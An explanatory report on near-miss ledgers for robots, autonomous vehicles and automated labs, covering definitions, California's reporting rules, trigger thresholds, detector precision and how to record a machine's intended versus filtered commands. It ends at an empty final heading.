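# Near-miss ledgers for robots and automated laboratories: what to record and how to learn from it

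## What is a near-miss ledger, and how does it differ from an ordinary machine log?

A near-miss ledger is a lasting record of the times when a machine's operation nearly led to harm. Each entry records one near miss, the evidence for it, a judgement of how serious it was, and the change someone made in response. The machines covered act with some independence: mobile robots in warehouses, robot arms, self-driving vehicles, and automated laboratories, where equipment mixes, heats and measures chemicals with few people in the room.

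The practice of reporting close calls is older than the machines this report covers. American pilots report theirs to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and chemical plants, railways and hospitals run their own schemes, usually called near-miss reporting. Most of these schemes depend on a person noticing the event and deciding to write it down. A pilot who almost hits another aircraft usually knows it. But when a robot brakes for a worker in a quiet aisle at night, the worker may walk on without reporting it, and then the only record is in the robot's data files, where it looks like any other stop.

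An older US Navy aviation safety instruction defines a hazard as a potential cause of damage or injury that people can control. A heavy vehicle moving among warehouse workers is a hazard. An accident is an event in which harm happens. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because something stopped it or by luck. A barrier is anything that can stop a hazard from causing harm, such as a guard rail, a piece of software or an alert colleague. Nuclear engineers use several independent barriers so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm, an approach they call defence in depth.

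### The machine and what can overrule it

Most autonomous machines work in a loop. Sensors such as cameras, laser scanners, force gauges and thermometers measure the surroundings and the machine itself, and software turns the measurements into an estimate of what is where. A planner uses that estimate to pick the next action, such as driving down an aisle or grasping a bottle. A controller then converts the plan into commands for motors, heaters or valves, and keeps correcting them as the machine drifts from the plan. The intended action is what the machine would do next if nothing intervened, and the executed action is what the motors, heaters or valves actually do. The two usually match, and a near miss is often the moment when they differ.

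Some safeguards should operate outside this loop and not depend on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in machines that act physically, argues for a layer of local protection: force limits, collision reflexes, fail-safe brakes, and interlocks, which block an action unless some condition holds. The planner should not be able to override these directly. This is partly because high-level planning can tolerate a variable delay but braking cannot, and a numerically correct command may still be unsafe if it arrives late. The planner can also be wrong about the scene, and a safeguard that relies on the planner's picture of the scene inherits the error. Independence is hard to achieve because two safeguards that look separate may share a processor, a calibration or a power supply.

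An act that changes or stops the intended action is an intervention, and the plainest kind is a stop. Stops come from three places.

A person can stop the machine. For example, the safety driver in a self-driving car may brake for a cyclist when the car has not slowed down. If the driver then keeps control, the intervention is also a takeover. People are good at handling ambiguous situations that unfold slowly, but they react much too slowly to prevent many collisions. According to the survey, an emergency button protects nobody if the operator lacks the time, training or physical access to use it.

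A software limit can also stop it. For example, if the planning program in an automated laboratory sends a heater setting above the maximum that staff have entered for that solvent, the controller rejects the command. The limit compares a number in the command with a permitted number, so it can act before anything in the room has changed. A safety filter is a type of software limit that checks every command and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one, so the machine may continue without visibly stopping.

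The third source is a sensor. A robot arm reaches into a bin and presses against an unexpected object, a force gauge in its wrist registers the push, and the arm halts. The cause here is a measurement of the physical world, which can be wrong if, for example, a camera lens is dirty.

A machine's safe state is the condition in which it can remain without causing harm, and it depends on the machine and the job. Halting isn't always safe. A two-legged robot that freezes may fall over, and an arm holding something hot may need to put it down first.

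### An invented example: the warehouse robot

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A warehouse robot travels along an aisle at 1.5 m/s. Its planner has not recognised a worker standing in its path, so the planned route continues straight ahead. A laser scanner, wired to a separate safety function, detects the worker 1.2 m away. After a 0.2 s delay, the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s².

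The robot travels 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 m at full speed during the delay. Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration, or 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.75 m. It travels 1.05 m in total and stops 0.15 m short of the worker.

| Time since detection | Speed | Distance covered | Gap to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 1.50 m/s | 0.00 m | 1.20 m |
| 0.2 s | 1.50 m/s | 0.30 m | 0.90 m |
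| 0.7 s | 0.75 m/s | 0.86 m | 0.34 m |
| 1.2 s | 0.00 m/s | 1.05 m | 0.15 m |

An ordinary motion log records the robot's speed and position over time, which are the second and third columns, but not the last column. From the log alone, an engineer can learn that a robot moving at 1.5 m/s stopped in a little over a second, but not that the robot's plan was to keep moving or that a person was there. The curve would look the same if the robot had braked for a cardboard box, or for a speck of dust on the scanner (a false stop, meaning an intervention without real danger).

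The margin was thin. Another 0.1 s of delay would have added 0.15 m of travel and used up the whole gap.

### Does a stop that worked count as a near miss?

Safety professionals disagree about this, and the disagreement decides whether the warehouse event gets into a ledger at all.

For a doctoral thesis on hospitals, *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, Woodier (2023) put the same short scenarios to 14 people who work on safety in healthcare and 22 from aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power. In one scenario, a computer system prevents an unsafe prescription. Seven of the 14 healthcare participants called that a near miss, while 21 of the 22 from the other industries called it a non-event because the system had worked as designed. When a nurse caught the error instead, "near miss" was the most common answer in both groups.

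The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) describes an influential model from the chemical industry that supports the same view. It divides a near miss into four phases, which are an initial failure, a dangerous situation, inadequate defences, and an informal recovery, mostly by people, that prevents an accident. The recovery makes the event a near miss. If the official defences hold, the system has only returned to normal. The warehouse robot's scanner is an official defence and it held, so on this reading the event in the aisle was not a near miss.

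Chemical engineers now count near misses differently. The *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), published by an industry body called the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), counts every "demand" on a safety system as a near miss, even when the system responds perfectly. For example, it includes a high-pressure interlock shutting off the feed to a reactor. The reasoning is that the process had already moved some way toward harm, and that a rising number of such demands is a warning. CCPS defines a near miss in general as an undesired event that could have done harm "under slightly different circumstances", and a difference of a tenth of a second surely fits that definition.

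For robots, the broader count is better because people react too slowly to handle most fast physical hazards. Automatic protection has to handle them, so a ledger that left out successful automatic stops would leave out much of what goes wrong with planners. Those who prefer the narrower count are right that volume is a problem. A scanner may trip many times a day for reasons nobody needs to study, so a site that counts everything will need some way to sort the entries. The warehouse stop is interesting because the scanner was doing a job the planner should already have done.

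People also disagree about whether a lucky escape is a near miss. The Institute of Medicine's definition includes harm avoided by chance. But when Woodier described a patient who received a medicine and happened not to react to it, most participants in both groups called it an incident, on a par with actual harm, because the error had reached the patient. Woodier's proposed definition counts lucky escapes only if the events stopped before the error reached the patient. The robot equivalent would be a worker who steps out of the aisle for some unrelated reason a moment before the robot arrives, without anyone braking or any barrier acting. Such a case belongs in a ledger more clearly than most because it shows a path to harm with no safeguard, but nothing triggers a recording of it.

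Woodier argues that the significant near misses are those in which luck or a person prevented harm, since neither will work reliably next time, and therefore uses "barrier" only for safeguards that need no human. For machines with an operator beside them, it is more useful to count people as barriers too, as long as the record shows which kind of barrier worked.

Definitions also differ on whether a near miss can involve minor harm. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), reviewing near-miss reporting for the US Department of Defense, describe near misses as events with serious potential but "few, if any, consequences", which would include a bruise. Under the stricter definition, which allows no harm, an event in which a robot bruises a worker is an accident. Either definition can work if a site applies it consistently. Companies set their own definitions, as the American Institute of Chemical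 Engineers (AIChE) reminds plant workers, so counts from two companies are hard to compare.

### Log, recorder, report and ledger

A continuous data log is a running file of what the machine measured and did, and robots produce a great deal of this data. Many run on ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source robot software that includes a tool for saving the messages passed between the robot's programs. A post on the Open Robotics forum, *The accountability gap in ROS2*, complains that such a recording shows what the robot did, but engineers almost always have to reconstruct by hand why it did it. Nothing in the recording links "robot stopped" to the clause of the safety policy that required the stop. This is one practitioner's view, and the post invites corrections, but it fits the warehouse case closely. Logs can also make a machine look more reliable than it is. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey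 of learning robots, warns that human takeovers can hide a machine's failures unless the record separates human control from autonomous control. Without that separation, when a person steps in and finishes the job, the log shows only that the job was finished.

A black-box recorder is a log built for investigators. Stanford HAI's *Should Self-driving Cars and Care-bots all Come with Black Box Recorders?* (2021) describes how aircraft recorders preserve a second-by-second history of the aircraft's systems and the pilots' actions, and argues that robots and self-driving cars should have them too. Some fields have formal standards for these recorders. The recorder provides raw evidence, and someone still has to know which seconds to examine.

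Investigators write an accident report after harm has occurred, working backwards to find the cause. The report usually covers one event in some depth. If nobody gets hurt and nothing breaks, there is normally no report.

| Record | Main use | What it would hold of the warehouse stop |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous data log | Debugging and routine operation | Speed falling from 1.5 m/s to zero; the scanner data too, if someone chose to save it |
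| Black-box recorder | Reconstruction after a crash | The same seconds in protected storage, among many hours of others |
| Accident report | Explaining harm | Nothing, because no harm occurred |
| Near-miss ledger | Preventing a later accident | The planned route, the detection at 1.2 m, the 0.15 m gap, a judgement of what failed, and the change that followed |

A ledger draws on the log and may draw on the recorder. The first thing it adds is selection, in which a rule or a person picks this stop out of thousands as worth keeping. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that operators record unexpected stops, repeated retries, abnormal contact and human corrections as well as obvious near misses, and save the proposed action next to the executed one. In the warehouse, comparing the two actions exposes the problem, since the planner proposed to continue but the wheels stopped.

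Someone then has to assess what failed, what held, and how much it matters. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth*, a paper on accident precursors in industries such as aviation and chemicals, describes this as a way to "harvest value" from near-miss data by ranking the risks, finding the mechanism behind each failure and guiding improvements. AIChE advises that some near misses need no investigation, but that staff must still report, collect and analyse them, because a serious trend may show only across many small events. A near-miss entry also records a barrier that worked, which an accident report often can't. The Institute of Medicine considers this information underused. It would be useful to know, for instance, that the scanner repeatedly corrects for the planner's errors in one aisle.

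The last addition is the link to a change. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a small, real example in which an AI agent wrote a program that made an RB-Y1 robot lift a bucket while squatting. The lift overloaded a wrist and the robot stopped. The operator told the agent to have the robot stand up before lifting, and the agent kept this as a rule for later programs. Two other rules in the paper came from minor accidents rather than near misses, when the robot's base swung into a cabinet and another robot's elbow hit a camera. A rule is only part of a ledger entry. An engineer who wants to delete "stand up before lifting" a year later to save a few seconds also needs to be able to find the record of the overloaded wrist.

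## Which events should be entered?

If a successful automatic stop can be a near miss, a busy warehouse will produce more candidates than anyone can study. A safety team can record every intervention, or it can use a trigger, which is a rule or human decision to save an event as a possible near miss.

If everything is recorded, nobody has to guess in advance what will matter, but each entry gets less of the reviewer's attention. A reviewer with 400 stops to get through, most of them for boxes left in an aisle, may spend the same few seconds on a worker who was 0.15 m from the robot as on a box. The total is also easy to misread, because an operator who stops a robot at the first doubt generates more entries than one who waits. If managers judge operators by their totals, the easiest way for operators to improve them is to intervene less.

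A trigger saves attention but misses events its author didn't foresee. These omissions are hard to spot from the ledger alone, because there is no entry to show that anything happened. California has now tried something close to each approach with self-driving cars and has published its reasons for changing.

### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to test self-driving cars on public roads, and from 2014 it required them to report "disengagements" every year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition: a deactivation of the self-driving mode, either because the technology had detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. The DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous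 Vehicle Disengagement* (2021), had one row per event, giving the date, the vehicle, the kind of road, who started the disengagement (the car's own system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and what caused it.

The last full set of disengagement reports covered more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The California DMV announced the set in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) and warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. Five days later, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog compared the companies in *New CA DMV Numbers* (2026), reporting that Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles per disengagement, Waymo's 19,234 and Zoox's 60,682.

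Zoox's ratio is about three times Waymo's and 94 times Nuro's, but that doesn't show its cars are safer by the same factors, because one company may test on harder streets than another or tell its drivers to take over sooner. A change within one company is more interesting. Nuro's average had been 2,044 miles the year before, and a fall that steep is worth explaining even if the cause turns out to be a tougher route.

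The California DMV dropped the reports in its 2026 rules. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included takeovers that drivers made routinely or as a precaution. The companies had pressed for the change. The DMV's earlier *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that the industry collectively opposed expanding the reports and preferred more direct measures, such as collision rates compared with those of human drivers.

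The DMV described the old duty as covering any deactivation, but the definition mentioned only failures and safety. Companies presumably had to decide for themselves when safety "required" a takeover, which would be another reason to distrust the comparison.

I think the DMV's criticism is right about the total number of disengagements, which is a poor score for a company. It is weaker about the individual entries, because each one recorded a cause that an engineer could follow up.

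### What California collects now

The California DMV's new rules took effect on April 28, 2026. They replace the disengagement report with three reports, and the adopted text specifies what each must contain.

| Report | Event that sets it off | What the company supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover after a system failure (section 227.56) | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degraded performance keeps the automated system from driving reliably | Date and time; coordinates; underlying causes, from nine categories, in plain language |
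| Immobilised vehicle (227.58) | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so that someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Date and time; coordinates; vehicle number; speed limit; minutes stopped; attempts to move it and what finally worked; whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or station, interfered with an emergency scene, stood on rail tracks, or was one of several stuck within 50 m |
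| Hard braking (227.66) | The automated system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 s and sheds at least 3 m/s, on a public road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Date and time; coordinates; vehicle number; type of object perceived; distance and closing speed; total speed lost; highest braking rate averaged over 0.5 s |

The nine causes of a system failure are software, hardware, other road users, weather, road surface or traffic, construction, lost communication, other emergencies, and collisions. Companies must also report the miles each car drove in autonomous mode (227.60), which gives the exposure, or how much driving the events occurred over.

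Section 227.56 requires companies to report a takeover even when their simulations predict that there would have been no crash without it.

The narrower definition can still exclude useful events. Suppose a test driver brakes for a cyclist the car has failed to detect, while every component is working normally. The rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents reliable driving "on a sustained basis", and a company could reasonably argue that one missed cyclist doesn't qualify. The takeover would plainly have been reportable under the old definition. A planner's mistake that a person corrected is one of the most useful entries a near-miss ledger can have.

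The braking report has a different bias. At exactly 5 m/s² a car loses only 2.5 m/s in half a second, so a short stop must last longer or be harder than the minimum to qualify. The DMV changed its proposed threshold because too many reports of benign manoeuvres could mislead the public, and it limited the rule to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. Limiting the rule to faster roads makes sense if the concern is a car hitting the robotaxi from behind, but it excludes a sudden stop for a child on a 25 mph street.

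Braking reports also apply only to cars on testing permits, so companies don't file them for their commercial driverless services. The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* has no field for what the car had planned to do or for any change made afterwards. The DMV had proposed that companies applying to change a driverless testing permit describe the causes of each braking event and the remedy. It dropped the proposal after companies objected to the manual work, though it can still request details of a particular incident. The reports are still useful for finding events for someone else to investigate.

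According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reporting began on August 26, 2026, and companies with commercial permits had to submit their first quarterly reports by September 30. No figures from the new reports appear to have been published by early December.

### A crash register misses most of this

The federal government's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report automated-vehicle crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). California now requires companies to send it the same reports, and will continue to do so even if NHTSA withdraws the order.

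A crash is easier to define than a near miss, but many events in a crash register reveal little about the machine. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reviewed Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County. Of 186 in the year to early October, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped, and more than 80% caused no apparent injury. A crash register includes a scrape against a stationary robotaxi but omits a case where a robotaxi misses a pedestrian by a hand's width.

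### Measuring how close it was

Two simple quantities can serve as triggers for any machine that moves. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For the warehouse robot, at the moment the scanner detected the worker:

1.2 m ÷ 1.5 m/s = 0.8 s

Required deceleration is the steady braking that would just bring the machine to rest at the object. It equals the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap:

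1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.2) ≈ 0.94 m/s²

This ignores the 0.2 s delay. By the time the brakes came on, the gap was 0.90 m and the required deceleration had risen to 1.5² ÷ (2 × 0.90) = 1.25 m/s². The brakes can deliver 1.5 m/s², so the stop needed 83% of their capacity.

The two measures can give different results. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s with a worker 0.4 m ahead also has a time to collision of 0.8 s, but it needs to decelerate at only 0.31 m/s² to stop in time. After the same delay, it needs 0.42 m/s², which is 28% of its braking capacity. A trigger based on time alone would treat the two events as equally close.

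California's braking threshold would never trigger a report for this robot, even if it stopped a centimetre from the worker every night. The threshold requires braking of more than 5 m/s², and the robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s². It also requires a drop in speed of at least 3 m/s, which is twice the speed at which the robot was travelling.

Lowering the numbers wouldn't quite fix this. The robot's safety function brakes at 1.5 m/s² whether the worker is 1.2 m or 5 m away, so the braking rate is the same for a close call and a comfortable stop, but the required deceleration differs. A site might start by entering any stop for a person that needed more than half of the available braking once the delay was over. At full speed, that would include every detection closer than 1.8 m. The one-half threshold is a judgement, and the team should adjust it after seeing which stops it catches.

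Both measures depend on the gap closing, so they miss a robot that passes alongside a worker with 5 cm to spare. Catching that event requires a minimum clearance. Other machines need other quantities. A robot arm might use contact force as a share of its limit, and a heater might use the minutes left before the temperature reaches its limit at the present rate of rise.

### Why false stops belong in the record

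A false stop should be entered even if nobody was hurt, because an unnecessary stop on a road can cause a crash. NHTSA investigated Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, after complaints that its cars braked hard without good reason and that other vehicles had rear-ended them. According to the California State Assembly, NHTSA closed the case in August 2024 after Cruise recalled its software to correct the problem.

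A stop can also be dangerous because of where it happens. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that a routing error had sent onto US Route 101, a freeway it wasn't qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles went around it safely, but after more than two minutes an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

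According to the article's review of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, the company's own mistakes were almost always excessive caution. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of the crashes, but caution wasn't to blame for all of these, since in 24 of them the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or a traffic light, as any driver would.

The machine's own record is usually not enough to tell a false stop from a real one. California's form allows "no recognized object" as the trigger for braking, but that entry doesn't necessarily mean the stop was false, because the system may have failed to recognise something that was there. Data from a scanner that measures only distance can't resolve this either, so someone has to look at a camera image before labelling the stop false.

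False stops are worth keeping as a group once they are labelled. If they cluster in one aisle, the cause may be a reflective shelf or a dirty lens. Workers who often see a robot stop for nothing may also start to expect it to stop for them, or ask someone to make the scanner less sensitive.

### Flags from people and from trained software

People notice problems that no threshold was set to detect. In May 2026, Elliot Slade was a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a freeway construction zone with police in pursuit. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026), Slade described the car speeding up as it passed signs and lights. California also gave outsiders a formal way to report problems this year. Since July, a police officer who sees a driverless car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must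 pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

In a workplace, the equivalent can be a button on the robot or on a phone that saves the surrounding data and lets the worker add an explanation later. If nobody presses the button, that is still only weak evidence that nothing happened.

A learned detector is software trained on events that people have labelled as near misses or routine. It gives each new event a score, and the site chooses a cut-off. It can pick up combinations that a single threshold misses, such as a robot hesitating twice while a worker steps backwards. But if most of the training examples are events in which a barrier acted, the detector will mainly learn to find more of those.

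A detector's quoted accuracy can be very misleading because near misses are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet makes 10,000 automatic stops in a month and 20 of them are near misses. The detector finds 90% of the near misses and wrongly flags 2% of the other stops. It would then flag about 218 stops, of which only 18 would be near misses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
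| Near misses | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other stops | 200 | 9,780 | 9,980 |

The detector classifies about 98% of the stops correctly, which is less than the 99.8% it would get by never flagging anything. The useful measures are recall and precision. Recall is the share of real near misses that the detector finds (18 of 20, or 90%), and precision is the share of its flags that are real (18 of 218, or about 8%). A reviewer would have to check roughly 12 events for each near miss, which is tolerable for 218 events but unmanageable for 10,000.

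Precision is easy to measure because someone reviews the flagged events anyway, but recall is much harder. If a reviewer checks 300 of the unflagged stops at random and finds no near misses, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. That would mean about 98 missed near misses, compared with 18 found. A better test is to stage near misses, for instance by pushing a mannequin into the aisle, and count how many the detector catches. Staged events are tidier than real ones, so this test probably overestimates recall. The detector also needs to be tested again in each new warehouse, because the lighting, layout and robots differ.

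### Near misses that no barrier noticed

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo robotaxis drove into an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. The California DMV still barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", as Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports.

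A regulator judged events without a collision serious enough to take a fleet off the freeways, yet none of the standard reports was designed to capture them. Crash reports cover only collisions, and takeover reports cover only cars with a test driver, which these cars didn't have. Immobilisation reports cover only cars that get stuck, and braking reports cover only testing. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June because their software sometimes failed to recognise construction zones, and a trigger that relies on the same software to recognise danger can miss the same hazards.

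The remedy is to look for danger separately from interventions. In the warehouse, a program can continuously calculate time to collision from the raw scanner distances, whether or not the robot brakes. It would then record the worker who steps out of the aisle just before the robot arrives. It would also flag every shelf the robot approaches before turning, so it needs a map of fixed objects to ignore. Afterwards, staff can check routes against information the robot lacked, such as a list of closed aisles, and rerun old sensor data through newer software. These methods will still miss some events, so it is worth having a person review a few ordinary hours of operation now and then.

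### A rule for deciding

Under the rule below, a team keeps a simple count of all events and writes full entries only for those it is likely to learn from. It should write full entries for borderline events too, because it will grade severity later.

1. Count every intervention automatically, with its time, place, machine and the barrier that acted. Count operating hours as well.
2. Make a full entry whenever a person reports danger or steps in to prevent harm, whatever the thresholds show.
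3. Make a full entry when an automatic barrier acts to protect a person and the intended action would have continued toward them.
4. Make a full entry when the margin falls below the site's limit, even if nothing intervened. For the warehouse robot, the limit could be half of the available braking, plus a minimum clearance for passing people.
5. Make a full entry when a stop leaves the machine somewhere dangerous.
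6. Leave other stops in the count, including confirmed false stops. If one machine or place produces an unusual number, open a single entry for the whole group.
7. Each month, review a random sample of the events and ordinary running time that the rule left out. If a near miss turns up, enter it and consider changing the rule.

The warehouse stop qualifies under steps 3 and 4. A gentle stop for a cardboard box would only be counted, unless such stops kept happening in the same aisle. When the team changes a threshold, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a few months, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a drop in entries came from safer robots or from the new threshold.

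## How can a machine's intended action be recorded?

Under the third step of that rule, a stop gets a full entry if the robot would otherwise have continued toward a person. The motion log can't show whether it would have, because a robot that had planned to halt there could leave the same trace. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a paper on software agents, distinguishes between a log that covers an action, by showing that it happened, and one that lets someone recover the action, by holding enough detail to reconstruct it. The warehouse log covers the stop, but to recover it an engineer also needs the command that the planner issued before the scanner overrode it. A program has to save that command at the time, because no sensor can measure it afterwards.

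### Four levels of intention

A robot's intention exists at several levels of detail, and each level can be wrong while the others are right.

| Level | In the warehouse | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Task goal | Collect a pallet from the far end of the aisle | The instruction, who or what issued it, and when |
| Plan | Drive straight down the aisle without stopping | The chosen route, the rejected alternatives, and the map and detected objects that the planner used |
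| Predicted path | Be 3.0 m further on in 2 s | Each predicted position and speed, with the time it refers to |
| Motor command | Drive at 1.5 m/s | The command before and after any correction |

The goal in the warehouse was harmless, but the plan was wrong because the planner's list of objects didn't include the worker. If the plan had included a stop but the motor command had still been 1.5 m/s, the fault would have been in the controller, and retraining the planner to recognise people would not have fixed it.

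The record should include the planner's picture of the scene, because a dangerous plan can look sensible without it. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), by Or, who heads the company STATE16, describes a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s. The robot needs 0.95 m to stop, including a safety margin, but an obstruction has cut the reliably clear distance to 0.8 m. Its map is out of date, so the proposed shortcut looks safe there. The paper proposes saving the observations, the estimated state of the world, the proposed action, the constraints in force, the evidence, the decision and any fallback as one event.

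*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) lists what a planner built from explicit rules holds in memory while it works: the active constraints, the candidate paths, the safety checks, the parts of each score and the final choice. The planner can supply these values along with the chosen route. They are good evidence of why it chose that route because it used them to make the choice.

Every level also needs time stamps, preferably from one clock. The useful ones mark when the sensors took the measurement, when the software finished deciding, and when the command took effect. If the planner worked from an image 0.4 s old, the warehouse robot had moved 0.6 m since the camera took it. Some robots carry out one sequence of movements while computing the next, as *Physical AI* describes, so the record must also show which sequence the robot was carrying out.

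The last item is the software version, including the settings of the planner and the safety functions. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for logging software agents, stores a hash of each program, a short code computed from the program's file. A hash is more reliable than a version number typed by hand, which someone can forget to update.

### How a safety filter changes a command

A safety filter is a convenient place to record a machine's intended action because it handles the proposed and corrected commands together. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a filter into three parts: a monitor that checks whether a proposed action is safe, a fallback policy that can keep the machine safe, and a method for replacing actions that fail the check. Some filters switch entirely to the fallback, while others substitute the nearest allowed command. *Safe-SDL* (2026),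 a safety framework for automated laboratories, gives the mathematics for finding that command.

The filter starts with the command proposed by the planner. It then calculates a safety margin, h, which is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. The constraint limits how fast the margin may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

The number γ is called the gain. The permitted rate falls in proportion to the margin, so the machine may approach quickly from far away but only slowly when it is close. Finally, the filter searches the commands that satisfy the constraint for the one that minimises

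(allowed command − proposed command)²

If a command has several parts, such as speed and steering, the filter adds up their squared differences. When the proposed command already satisfies the constraint, the smallest possible difference is zero, so the filter passes the command through unchanged.

Suppose the warehouse robot has a filter of this kind instead of a scanner that triggers a full stop. The filter must keep the robot at least 0.5 m from any person, and its gain is 1 per second. With the worker 1.2 m away, the margin is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 m. Driving toward a stationary worker at speed v shrinks the margin by v metres every second, so the constraint becomes

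v ≤ 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 m/s

The planner has proposed 1.5 m/s. The allowed speed closest to that is 0.7 m/s, so the filter removes 0.8 m/s.

An entry needs both the intended speed of 1.5 m/s and the filtered speed of 0.7 m/s. With only the filtered speed, it would describe a robot moving cautiously near a person. Recording just the 0.8 m/s correction wouldn't show whether the robot had slowed from 1.5 to 0.7 m/s or from 0.8 m/s to a standstill. The entry also needs to include the active constraint, meaning the one that forced the change, because an aisle speed limit of 0.7 m/s would produce the same two speeds with nobody there. It should also include the distance and settings the filter used.

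The record also needs the measured speed. This simple filter assumes that the robot reaches the allowed speed at once, which it can't. With a 0.2 s delay and braking of 1.5 m/s², the robot would cover 0.89 m before it slowed to 0.7 m/s. The worker would then be 0.31 m away, well inside the keep-out distance. If the filter had detected the worker from 2 m or more, it would have started slowing the robot earlier and, ignoring the delay, would never have commanded more braking than the robot could deliver. A record of only the filtered commands would not show this problem, because the filter issued the command it was designed to issue.

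### What the size of the correction shows

The correction measures the difference between the planner's command and the filter's. It depends heavily on the gain, so it is unreliable as a danger score. The table shows the same robot and worker at 1.2 m under three settings. The last column gives the hardest braking the filter would command if it detected the worker from far away.

| Gain (per second) | Allowed speed | Speed removed | Hardest braking requested |
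|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 m/s | 1.15 m/s | 0.75 m/s² |
| 1 | 0.70 m/s | 0.80 m/s | 1.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 1.40 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 3.0 m/s² |

The most dangerous setting produces the smallest correction. With a gain of 2, the filter barely changes the command at 1.2 m, and it relies on braking twice as hard as the robot can manage. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar setting that adjusts a filter from permissive to early-intervening. The number of interventions depends just as much on how engineers define the margin and design the filter, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out. A new gain can therefore change the ledger's totals by itself, just as a new trigger threshold can.

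The correction also depends on what the planner proposed. If the planner had detected the worker and proposed 0.7 m/s, it would have needed no correction at the same distance. But a correction of zero can also mean that the planner and the filter used the same wrong distance, so neither detected a problem.

Sometimes there is no allowed command to compare with the intended one. If a worker steps out 0.4 m ahead of a robot that can't reverse, the margin is −0.1 m and the constraint requires reversing at 0.1 m/s or faster, so no command satisfies it. *FAITH* (2026) notes that the calculation doesn't identify a least harmful action in this situation. The entry should then record that the filter found no solution and what the fallback did, because a blank or a zero in the correction field would make one of the most serious events look minor.

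A series of corrections is more informative than a single one. If the planner keeps proposing 1.5 m/s as the robot approaches the worker, the correction grows at every step, which suggests that the planner never took the worker into account. If the proposed speed starts to fall after the first correction, the planner probably just responded late. Engineers need to read the later steps more cautiously with learned policies. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) warns that a filter's corrections can push such a policy away from the behaviour in its training examples. An odd proposal half a second into an intervention may therefore result from the intervention, so the last proposal before the filter acted is better evidence of what the policy would have done without it.

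### Commands that never ran

A command that a safeguard rejects may not appear in the physical data. When the laboratory controller in the first section rejects an excessive heater setting, the temperature curve stays flat.

In *LogLook*, Jiang, Tong and Bing (2026) built a simple execution log that keeps such commands. They used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to plan tasks for a simulated robot arm. After each action, the system adds a line with the action's number, the time step, the command, and the gripper's opening and height measured immediately afterwards. If the motion planner rejects the command, the system marks the line as not executed.

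Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of helping a model remember what it had done. In one version the system kept the log, and in the other the model relied mainly on a note that it rewrote at every step. Over 256 episodes the success rates were close, at 92.6% and 91.4%, partly because the motion planner sometimes failed at random. Excluding those failures, the version with the log failed 4 episodes and the version with the note failed 12. In five of the failures with the note, the model didn't count a repetition that the arm had completed, so it did one too many. In three others, the rewritten note omitted a fact such as which container hid which cube. The experiment covered only one model in simulation, but it is a good reason to have the control software write the record of commands.

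An entry that says only "not executed" doesn't explain much, and many such entries will be harmless. Jiang and colleagues' motion planner occasionally found no path even for ordinary moves, such as lowering the gripper a few centimetres onto a cube. A paper on controlling wireless networks, *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026), describes a fuller format that would suit robots too. Each rejection produces a receipt with a reason code, the conditions the command violated, a fingerprint of the system's state at the time, and the attempt number. The system can recognise duplicates by comparing the reason, the state and the action. If a laboratory planner submits the same forbidden temperature 40 times, the result is one entry with a count of 40, which shows that the planner didn't adapt to the refusal.

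### Policies without an explicit plan

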